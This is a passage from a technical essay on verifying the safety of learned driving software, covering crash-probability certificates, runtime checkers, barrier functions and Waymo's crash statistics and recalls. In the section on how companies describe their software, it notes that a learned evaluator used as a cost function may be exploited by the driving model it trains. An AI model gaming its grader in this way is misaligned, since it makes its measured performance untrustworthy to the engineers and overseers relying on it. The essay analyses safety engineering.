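A certificate for the crash probability works the same way, with a penalty of 1 for a crash and 0 for delay. In the example it gives 0.001/0.101, or just under 1 per cent per trip. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) trains networks as related certificates, called neural barrier certificates. Its tool, UniQQ, first tries to prove that a neural controller is safe with probability 1. If that fails, it computes upper and lower limits on the probability of safety, either for a fixed time or for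 ever. The tests covered four classic control problems rather than a full driving system.

The crash probability is worth certifying separately, because a certificate for the average cost alone gives only a loose limit on the average cost of the worst trips. In the example, the average cost per trip is 10.89, but the average over the worst 1 per cent of trips (the conditional value at risk) is about 990, because nearly all of them are crashes.

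### How far a car must drive to show that it is safe

Measuring a crash rate directly avoids assumptions about frames and models, but it takes a very long time. If a car has an accident with probability p in each kilometre, independently of the others, the probability of none in n kilometres is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A car with an accident rate of p per kilometre has a chance of about e⁻³, or just under 5 per cent, of driving 3/p kilometres without an accident. Driving that distance without an accident is therefore enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car's rate is below p. For a rate below 1 accident per 10 million kilometres, the car must drive 30 million kilometres without one. If it has one accident on the way, the distance rises to about 47 million kilometres.

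Fatal accidents are much rarer. A widely quoted estimate of the necessary test distance on German motorways is 6.62 billion kilometres, based on an average of one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. By the rule above, about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal accident would be enough to show that a car is better than this average. But a car with half the average rate would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident in that distance, and so of failing the test.

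The comparison is fairer over 6.62 billion kilometres, ten times 662 million. An average car would be expected to have 10 fatal accidents over that distance, and a car twice as safe would be expected to have 5. The chance of having 5 or fewer is about 7 per cent for the average car and 62 per cent for the safer one. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 kilometres a year would need 66 years to cover that distance, and a software update during that time could change the accident rate being measured.

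Proofs based on component error rates seem to avoid this problem because they need far less test data, but nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that misses in different frames are independent. A thousand labelled images are enough to measure a miss rate of 10 per cent to within about 2 percentage points. From that rate, the Markov chain gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the car misses a pedestrian in all five frames. Showing this directly would take 300,000 encounters with no pedestrian missed in all five frames. Testing for strong dependence takes far fewer encounters. If the true probability of five misses were 6.6 per cent, 45 complete encounters would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once.

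## Checkers that watch the controller while it drives

A company can leave a large controller unverified if a much smaller component, the checker, blocks its dangerous commands. The safety proof then has to cover only the trusted base, meaning the parts whose failure could cause a crash. These are the checker, whatever takes over when it blocks a command, and the sensors and brakes they depend on. A small trusted base matters because proving software correct takes a lot of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work.

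### Monitor and fallback

In the classic arrangement, a simple, carefully verified controller runs alongside the complex one, and a monitor switches to the simple one when necessary. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main controller that performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

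In Simplex, a general version of this arrangement, engineers find the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the car safe. The monitor hands control to the fallback before the car leaves that region. The monitor in the earlier highway trials followed a similar rule, braking the car whenever the network's choice would have left too little room to brake later.

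That monitor received exact positions from a simulator. On a real road, a large neural network usually has to detect the car ahead, and Simplex assumes it does so correctly. Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own simple perception system but concluded that this would not work. A monitor should be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions), and they argue that a conventional one can't be all three.

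Falling snow can defeat a monitor that is simple enough to verify easily. Suppose the monitor brakes when more than 10 per cent of the lidar's points come from something close. It may miss a motorcycle, which blocks a smaller share of the view. If the limit is much lower, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road. Software that tells snow from obstacles would solve this, but it would also make the monitor much harder to verify.

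### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues, from MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and a Brazilian university, instead require the main system to submit a certificate with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to submit but can't alter or invent them.

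To drive straight ahead, the main system submits a set of lidar points. Each point shows that the laser travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor makes three checks:

- Distance: every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- Spread: the points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set size.

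An obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider and taller than the gaps would block at least one of these rays, so a valid certificate rules it out. The main system can leave out reflections from snowflakes because the remaining points are still close enough together. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out those reflections too, the omission creates a hole in the points and the density check fails.

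The group tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates despite the confetti when there was enough space ahead. It rejected them when the researchers altered the main system to filter out the cables. These demonstrations did not measure an error rate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system, even though that system used no machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs the checks correctly, and used a solver to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

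The proof covers only fairly large obstacles. *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the work by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives a setting that rules out obstacles as narrow as 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At that distance, the check would reveal a car but not a motorcycle. Height is a bigger problem, because the lidar they used has only 16 rows, 2 degrees apart. At 96 metres the rows are more than 3 metres apart, so the check rules out only obstacles taller than that. On an open road, nearly horizontal rays may also hit nothing and never return, and a strict monitor would then reject an empty road.

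Chow and colleagues also designed a lane-following certificate that contains a camera image and two curves for the lane lines. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and a normal lane's width apart, then looks for matching lines in the image. They tested the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It detected several errors in where openpilot had placed the lines, although openpilot corrected each one within a few seconds. It also rejected certificates when a line was badly faded or hidden by other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than 5 metres.

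Sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line in a camera image, which is probably why a Tesla on Autopilot almost hit a barrier. Chow and colleagues therefore added lidar points to the certificate so that the monitor could check that the lines were on the ground. In a test with one taped line on the floor and the other on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the certificate. However, the monitor accepts the main system's estimate of where the ground is without evidence, so the code that finds the ground is still part of the trusted base. The group has not verified the lane monitors.

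### The Autoware study

A monitor can also check whether the software still behaves like a model that someone has proved safe. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* does this for Autoware, an open-source driving platform used in research and on real vehicles. The monitored component steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. Engineers wrote it by hand, but the monitor needs only its commands and the car's movements, so the method should also suit a learned controller.

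The model describes a car heading for a single point on the path. The controller may choose any curve and acceleration, as long as the point lies close to the curve and the car has enough distance left to reach the right speed. The study uses KeYmaera X to prove that the car then stays close to the curve and has roughly the right speed if it reaches the point. It also proves that some sequence of accelerations would get the car there.

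The study then ran Autoware on 163 driving tasks in two simulators, using a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. It divided the recordings into stretches, each following the car towards one point. The table shows the results for about 2,000 stretches in the more detailed simulator, with three settings for how accurately the car had to reach the point.

| Position tolerance | Speed tolerance | Met constraints and arrived | Broke constraints but arrived | Broke constraints and missed |
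|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.8 m/s | 43.7% | 3.8% | 39.8% |
| 0.2 m | 0.8 m/s | 77.3% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s | 77.7% | 6.4% | 4.8% |

In the remaining 11 to 13 per cent, the car started outside the conditions that the proof assumes. At every tolerance, the car reached the point whenever it met the constraints. This is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, because a car that stopped well short of the point could meet every constraint. The proof shows only that such a car could still arrive. The study also left out stretches in which the recording ended before the car arrived.

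A false alarm is a stretch in which the car broke the constraints but arrived anyway. With the middle setting, a monitor that braked at every violation would have braked on about one stretch in nine, and usually it would have been right to. The looser speed tolerance halves the misses but makes false alarms five times as common. The study checked recordings after the drives and leaves live intervention to future work. It also did not verify collision avoidance, so a car could meet every constraint while accurately following a path into another vehicle.

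### Learned danger scores and barrier functions

A neural network can learn a safety check that nobody can write by hand. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it watches, predicts how risky that component's output is, and can trigger a fallback. Because the monitor and the component share inputs, corrupted inputs can mislead both.

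A barrier function is easier to prove things about. It gives every state of the car a number B, and Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, require three conditions:

- In every starting state, B is zero or less.
- In every unsafe state, B is greater than zero.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the car's motion is making it fall.

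The car could get from a starting state to an unsafe one only if B rose through zero, which the last condition makes impossible. The car is therefore safe for a trip of any length.

Engineers find a barrier by proposing a candidate, verifying it and repairing it if it fails. Suppose a car starts within 0.5 metres of the centre of its lane and must stay within 1.5 metres of it. Its controller steers well near the centre but badly further out, so the offset y changes at a rate of −0.5y + 0.4y³ metres per second. The first candidate is B = y² − 1.44, which is zero at an offset of 1.2 metres. There the car drifts outwards at about 0.09 metres per second, so B is rising, and the verifier returns this state as a counterexample. The repaired version, B = y² − 1, meets all three conditions. It is zero at 1 metre, where the car moves back towards the centre at 0.1 metres per second.

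Tuncali and colleagues automated this process for a simulated car with a neural controller that followed a straight path at constant speed. Their software fitted a quadratic formula to simulated drives, and a solver searched for states in which the formula's value did not fall. Whenever the solver found one, the software simulated a drive from that state and fitted the formula again. Average verification times ranged from half a minute to 12 minutes, and the largest controller, with 1,000 neurons, took about two and a half minutes. But the car's state consisted of only two numbers, its distance from the path and its angle relative to the path, and the controller received both without error.

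The neural barrier certificates mentioned earlier use a network for B instead of a formula. As with certificates for expected cost, how engineers found B doesn't affect the proof.

This kind of barrier proves one particular controller safe. To use B as a checker, engineers require the fallback, rather than the main controller, to meet the condition at zero, and the monitor switches to the fallback before B can rise above zero. The main controller can then be any network, and the company can retrain it without repeating the proof.

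### What to prove about a learned checker

Let X be the set of states that the proof covers. For each state x, let S(x) be the set of safe actions, meaning those after which the fallback can still prevent a collision. The essential property is

for every x in X and every action u: if the checker accepts u in x, then u lies in S(x)

A checker that rejects everything satisfies this, just as a parked car satisfies a rule against collisions. It must therefore also reject few safe actions:

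P(the checker rejects u, given that u is safe) ≤ β

for some small β. The first property covers every case in a set, so a network verifier can prove it if the checker is small enough. The limit on false alarms is an average over the situations that the car actually meets, so engineers have to measure it.

If the checker gives each action a danger score and rejects those that reach a threshold, a verifier can calculate how high the threshold can be set without letting an unsafe action through. For example, if the verifier proves that every unsafe action scores at least 0.35, a threshold of 0.35 will reject all of them. Test drives will then show whether that threshold causes too many false alarms.

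For a checker that works directly from camera images, S(x) depends on what is actually on the road, which no formula over pixels can define, so engineers can only measure how often the checker misses a danger.

### The cost of missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose a controller proposes something unsafe once every 10,000 kilometres, and every unsafe action that the checker accepts leads to an accident. If the checker misses 1 per cent of unsafe actions, the accident rate is

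0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per kilometre

or one per million kilometres. But if both components rely on one camera, the checker may fail in the same situations as the controller. If it misses 30 per cent of the controller's errors, the rate is 0.00003 per kilometre, 30 times as high. At 2,000,000 per accident, the expected cost is 200 per kilometre without the checker, 2 with separate sensors and 60 with the shared camera.

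The 1 per cent therefore has to be the miss rate for the controller's own errors. A miss rate from general testing may be far too low, because some situations are hard for any system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way round this for a checker simple enough to have no faults at all. They use the probability p that it has any fault. A checker either has a fault or doesn't, whatever situation the car is in, so it is legitimate to multiply:

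accident rate ≤ m + f × p

Here f is the rate of unsafe proposals and m is the rate of accidents caused by parts that the controller and checker share. If engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that a short, verified checker has no fault, the second term is 0.0001 × 0.001, or one accident per 10 million kilometres. This reasoning does not apply to a network known to miss 1 per cent of dangers, because that network is already known to be imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, later considered a second system that is only "quasi-perfect".

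The shared term m sets a minimum accident rate. If the camera causes 29 per cent of the controller's errors and prevents the checker from detecting any of them, even an otherwise perfect checker leaves an accident rate of 0.000029 per kilometre.

In the next table, the checker has its own sensors and rejects any action with a danger score above the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. Each false alarm delays the car by 15 seconds, which costs 0.10 at the earlier price of 0.40 a minute. The last column also assumes that one false alarm in 100,000 causes an accident, for instance because the car behind can't stop in time. All costs are per kilometre.

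| Threshold | Dangers missed | False alarms | Cost of missed dangers | Cost of delay | Total | Total with accidents from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 10 per km | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 201.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 1 per km | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 20.30 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1 per 100 km | 2.00 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1 per 10,000 km | 20.00 | 0.00001 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

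If false alarms only cause delays, 0.2 is the best of these thresholds, even though the car stops unnecessarily every kilometre. If false alarms can also cause accidents, 0.5 is much better. The choice depends heavily on how dangerous an unnecessary stop is, which is hard to measure because such accidents are rare.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a dangerous false alarm on American Airlines Flight 903, which stalled several times in 1997. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor treated such rates as impossible and flagged an electronic data link as failed. The system reset the link, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover control. The monitor had worked exactly as specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have helped.

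### When a better controller makes the car less safe

A measured miss rate can also become outdated when a company retrains the controller. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested five versions of a neural controller in the CARLA simulator, each trained more than the last. A hand-written monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The researchers ran every version through 2,400 scenarios and compared the same drives with and without the monitor.

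In heavy traffic without the monitor, the controller's second version crashed 0.69 times per kilometre and its fifth version 0.51 times. But the monitor prevented 75 per cent of the second version's crashes and only 60 per cent of the fifth's, so the crash rate with the monitor on rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre. Further training had mostly removed errors that the monitor would have caught. Across all traffic levels, an engineer who combined the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor's miss rate for the second would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual rate was 0.174.

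These cars were extremely unsafe, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. The monitor was also unrealistically harmless, because it could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so its false alarms never stopped the car. It raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of frames, which at ten frames a second would be one every 10 to 25 seconds if they were evenly spread.

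A proof that the checker accepts no unsafe action still holds after the controller is retrained, because it covers every action that any controller could propose. If the checker has only a measured miss rate, engineers must measure it again after every update, with the controller and checker running together.

### Whether a provable gate lets the car drive well

In the public exchange about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the advocate of provable safety proposed a gate, made of verified code, that would restrict what an unverified driving system can do. Another participant objected that the gate would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The advocate agreed that this was the hardest part of the proposal but did not think it was unsolvable. The advocate argued that right of way is simple if the car correctly detects the situation,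 that safe lane changes depend on a simple distance formula, and that otherwise the gate mostly has to limit speed.

The highway results support the advocate on control, since a short rule about distance and speed was enough to prevent every crash. But the car in front braked hard in those trials, so they are little evidence of how well the gated car would drive in ordinary traffic.

The objection is stronger for perception, because the advocate's reply assumes that the car detects the situation correctly. Jackson and colleagues object in much the same way, arguing that a conventional monitor can't be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. Their lidar certificate is a partial answer, but it shows how a gate can restrict driving. If the 96 metres needed to stop from 70 mph consist of 21 metres of reaction distance and 75 metres of braking distance, the car needs about 53 metres at 50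 mph and about 23 metres at 30 mph. The same spacing of points would rule out obstacles 90 centimetres wide at 70 mph, 50 centimetres at 50 mph and 21 centimetres at 30 mph. A car that must prove that no pedestrian is in its lane could therefore drive normally in a town, but would be too slow for a motorway. A lidar with finer resolution would raise that speed, so the limit comes from the equipment and is no reason to think such gates are impossible.

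Better sensors would not help with people who are about to enter the road. A gate can slow the car for everyone standing at the kerb, but this would make it very slow in a busy street. It can instead assume, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does at a red pedestrian light, that they will stay where they are. The car can then drive normally, but its proof no longer covers a person who steps out.

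## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Driverless taxis with learned controllers already carry passengers, and at least one company has added a learned checker. Crash records show how often these taxis injure people, but recall notices are more useful for judging verification methods because they describe what went wrong in particular situations.

### How companies describe their software

Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and its automated evaluator from one large model. Waymo says its engineers adapt this model to each task, then train smaller networks that imitate the adapted versions and run fast enough for use in the car or in large-scale simulation. The evaluator, called the Critic, helps train the driving network by reinforcement learning. It also flags poor driving in road recordings and checks in simulation whether a fix has worked.

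The Critic therefore acts as a learned cost function, so the driving software may learn to exploit its errors during training, and tests based on the Critic's scores may not detect this. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a robust Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Waymo also uses expert judgement and real driving data, which should reveal some of the Critic's errors.

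Waymo's AI-based onboard checker tests each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The company calls it independent, but in the 2025 description, the component that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the checker relies on those signals, a single perception error could cause errors in both components.

Nvidia says its software in the Mercedes CLA uses an end-to-end network for most driving and also runs a "parallel classical safety stack". This resembles the Simplex arrangement, in which a simpler controller can take over from a complex one. Nvidia describes the classical stack as safety-certified and says its Alpamayo model runs on the end-to-end stack. The version of Alpamayo released to researchers has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.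 That is about 70 times as many as the 138-million-parameter image classifier in the 2026 verification contest.

Mobileye, which developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, lists "mathematical safety models" next to a "learned driving policy" in *Driving the physical AI evolution*. It is developing a slower reasoning layer that can signal the planner to drive more cautiously or give way more often. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says this layer is not safety-critical, according to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. His claim is plausible if a fixed safety rule still limits every trajectory, though a mistaken signal to drive cautiously could cause delay.

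Understanding AI reports that Wayve, a British company, trains a single network for the whole driving task. None of these companies appears to have published a formal proof covering a learned component of a car in service. Waymo describes its aim as safety that is "proven, not just promised", but the evidence it offers comes from simulation, testing and road data.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

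| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals use the standard formula for counts of rare events and take the human rate as exact, so they don't account for any bias in the comparison.

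The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians instead of 93, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The data include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

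A peer-reviewed 2025 paper applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the paper found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The similar results over a much longer distance suggest that the early figures were not due to chance.

Crashes that people don't report to the police could bias the comparison. Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upwards, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent lower.

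The estimated reduction in injuries also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Differences in the human rate are the main reason the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Neither percentage would necessarily apply to a new city.

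The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92 per cent fewer than all human drivers. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. Waymo has not been able to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far such people drive.

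The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers have little snow. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. The comparison also combines data from many software versions, so it does not give the current version's crash rate.

### What an average crash rate shows

A crash rate is direct evidence about the accident part of an expected cost. If each crash with a serious injury or death costs 2,000,000, the accident price used earlier, those crashes cost about 0.01 per kilometre for Waymo and 0.27 for human drivers. If delay costs 0.40 per minute, about 38 seconds of extra delay per kilometre would cancel Waymo's saving. The crash comparison doesn't measure delay, so it can't establish which driver has the lower total cost.

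Nor can it establish what the car will do in a particular situation. The crash rate is a sum over all the kinds of situation i that the car meets:

crash rate = Σᵢ (how often i occurs per mile) × P(crash, given i)

Suppose a car always responds wrongly to a situation that occurs once every 100,000 miles, but only one error in 1,000 injures anyone. Over 271.3 million miles, it would make about 2,700 errors and cause about three injury crashes. Removing those crashes would raise Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82.1 to 82.4 per cent. That change is too small to detect, but a verifier that covered the situation would find the error immediately.

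### A utility pole in an alley

US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall of driverless taxis often means a software update.

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The company recalled 672 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision required four conditions. The pole stood within the road boundaries, with no hard road edge around it on the map. The perception system gave it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. It was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

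Perception and the map both failed. Waymo doesn't say whether the damage score was learned, but the failure resembles one in which a planner chooses a path that a network has scored too favorably. A proof about the planner would not have helped if it assumed the scores and the map were correct.

A lidar certificate like the one Jackson and colleagues proposed would probably have caught the error, because it requires evidence that the space is empty and doesn't depend on identifying the object. At low speed, the car has to check only a few metres ahead, where lidar points are close together and a utility pole would block several of them. The researchers designed it for driving straight in a lane, so engineers would have to adapt it for pulling over.

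### School buses and hand signals

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses, then drove on too soon. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software could then determine that a car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

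The fault lay in how two goals interacted. The cars already had features to avoid blocking buses, and these caused no such behaviour until the prediction method changed. A rule that would have prevented it is easy to write in temporal logic:

G( bus-signals-on ∧ stopped-for-bus → X stopped-for-bus )

This means that a car stopped for the bus stays stopped at the next step if the signals are on. If the decision logic is explicit enough to analyse, a verifier that allows any output from the predictor would quickly find the case in which the signals are on, the predictor reports that the car is blocking the bus, and the car moves. Tests of the old predictor could miss this case because that predictor never produced this output in the same circumstances. A monitor enforcing the rule could also have kept the car still if perception detected the signals.

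Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. A week later, an NHTSA official told the company about a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

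These later incidents show that the fix did not solve the whole problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so most incidents could have come afterwards even if the rate fell. For example, 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten would be a 70 per cent fall in the monthly rate.

A November 2026 recall involved a similar duty to stay stopped. It came after a collision in which a Waymo followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car needs to keep following the last instruction, because losing sight of an officer isn't a signal to go. A verifier that checks single images can't detect this failure, but a proof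 about the moving car could if its environment model included an officer who disappears from view.

### Closed freeway lanes and flood water

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and finished updating them on 29 June.

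Despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It reported no collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways starting 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. In late November it was still working on a permanent fix.

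A ranked set of rules could correct the wrong priority, but the right order isn't obvious. Entering a closed lane may be the best way to avoid a crash if the lane is empty, but it is dangerous if people are working there. Failure to recognise the closure is a perception problem, and engineers would have to use labelled recordings to measure how often it happens. A lidar certificate would be little help because a closed lane can be physically clear for a long way, whereas a check for empty space would have been enough in the utility pole case.

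On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car had detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but it did not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that could slow but not stop in such conditions on faster roads. Because the car had already detected the water, a better perception network, or a proof about the existing one, would not have changed the outcome. Checking the controller, in simulation or by proof, against a rule that the car must stop before possibly impassable water would have exposed the fault. The threshold for stopping is hard to set, since a car that stops for every large puddle could cause rear-end crashes.

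A collision near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows the importance of assumptions about the environment. NHTSA says a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and was hit by a Waymo car. Waymo reported minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation. A child running at 3 metres per second covers the last metre to the car's path in a third of a second. A car at 20 mph travels 3 metres in that time and needs another 5 metres to stop, even with hard braking. A guarantee of no collision would therefore require the car to pass parked vehicles extremely slowly, or would have to assume that nobody will run out. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets limits for such situations, but whether they would have prevented this collision depends on the speed assumed for a hidden child.

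### Failures that cause delay

US recalls cover safety defects and breaches of safety standards, so a car that only holds up traffic may never appear in a recall notice. The school-bus case shows that Waymo takes delays seriously enough to have designed features to keep its cars from blocking buses, and that trying to reduce delay can create a hazard.

Crash statistics measure only part of the harm done when a self-driving car blocks a road. Waymo's statistics include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not delays to passengers on a bus behind it or to an ambulance that has to find another route. A proof that the car never hits anything would not reveal the problem either, but a search for unexplained stops, like those Li and colleagues found in Interfuser, might.

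Several of Waymo's remedies have reduced the risk of crashes but added delay. After the flood, it restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding as an interim measure. In response to the closed lanes, it stopped driving on freeways altogether. If a 20-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes by freeway and 30 minutes on ordinary streets, the detour costs 0.36 per kilometre at the earlier price of delay. That is more than the 0.25 per kilometre that Waymo saves through fewer serious crashes on ordinary streets at the same prices, so delay is too large to leave out of the objective.

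### What authorities accept as evidence of safety

US federal law does not require companies to get approval for driving software before using it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears. States may also require permits, which California used to restrict Waymo's freeway driving. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 instead require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through design evidence and tests.

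Companies organise much of that evidence around four technical standards:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It recommends formal verification, among other methods, for software with the most demanding safety requirements.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has malfunctioned, for instance because a sensor performs badly in low sun. The flooded road is an example if the software behaved as designed.
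- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it and monitoring after release.
- UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain.

None of them requires a formal proof about a neural network. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That evidence can include a proof, along with test results, hardware analysis and procedures for handling incidents. A good safety case must also justify the assumptions behind the proof, such as a limit on perception errors.

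Waymo's safety case aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company divides up the possible hazards and has published the acceptance criteria that each new version must meet (Waymo, 2025). It says its crash statistics are a check on the process after release and do not establish that a system is safe enough. This is sensible, because crash data arrive only after people have been exposed to the risk. But the decision to release then depends on judgements that outsiders can't easily check.

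Outside assessors examine some of these processes. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4 driving (no human driver needed within set conditions) in May 2026. Certifying an approach does not prove that a particular network meets its specification.

China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A draft revision of the road traffic law would also make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated system is active.

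### Sifakis on simulated mileage

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, an automated form of formal verification. In an interview, he argued that the robotaxi industry still has no scientific method for showing that its cars are safe. He dismissed an American company's claim to have driven 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. In his view, simulated mileage is meaningless unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

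Sifakis's deeper objection is about coverage, or how many of the possible kinds of dangerous situation the tests include. For ordinary software, engineers can measure whether their tests have exercised every branch of the code. This measurement is of little use for a neural network, because a single image can run nearly all of the network's code without showing how it handles other images. Sifakis said that nobody has established an equivalent theory of coverage for self-driving cars, and that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

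Sifakis also said that China's emphasis on rules and compliance testing would be an advantage in the long run. In June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from about a hundred cars to 100,000 by 2030. This connection is a reason to be cautious about his view of China's approach, but it doesn't affect the argument about coverage.

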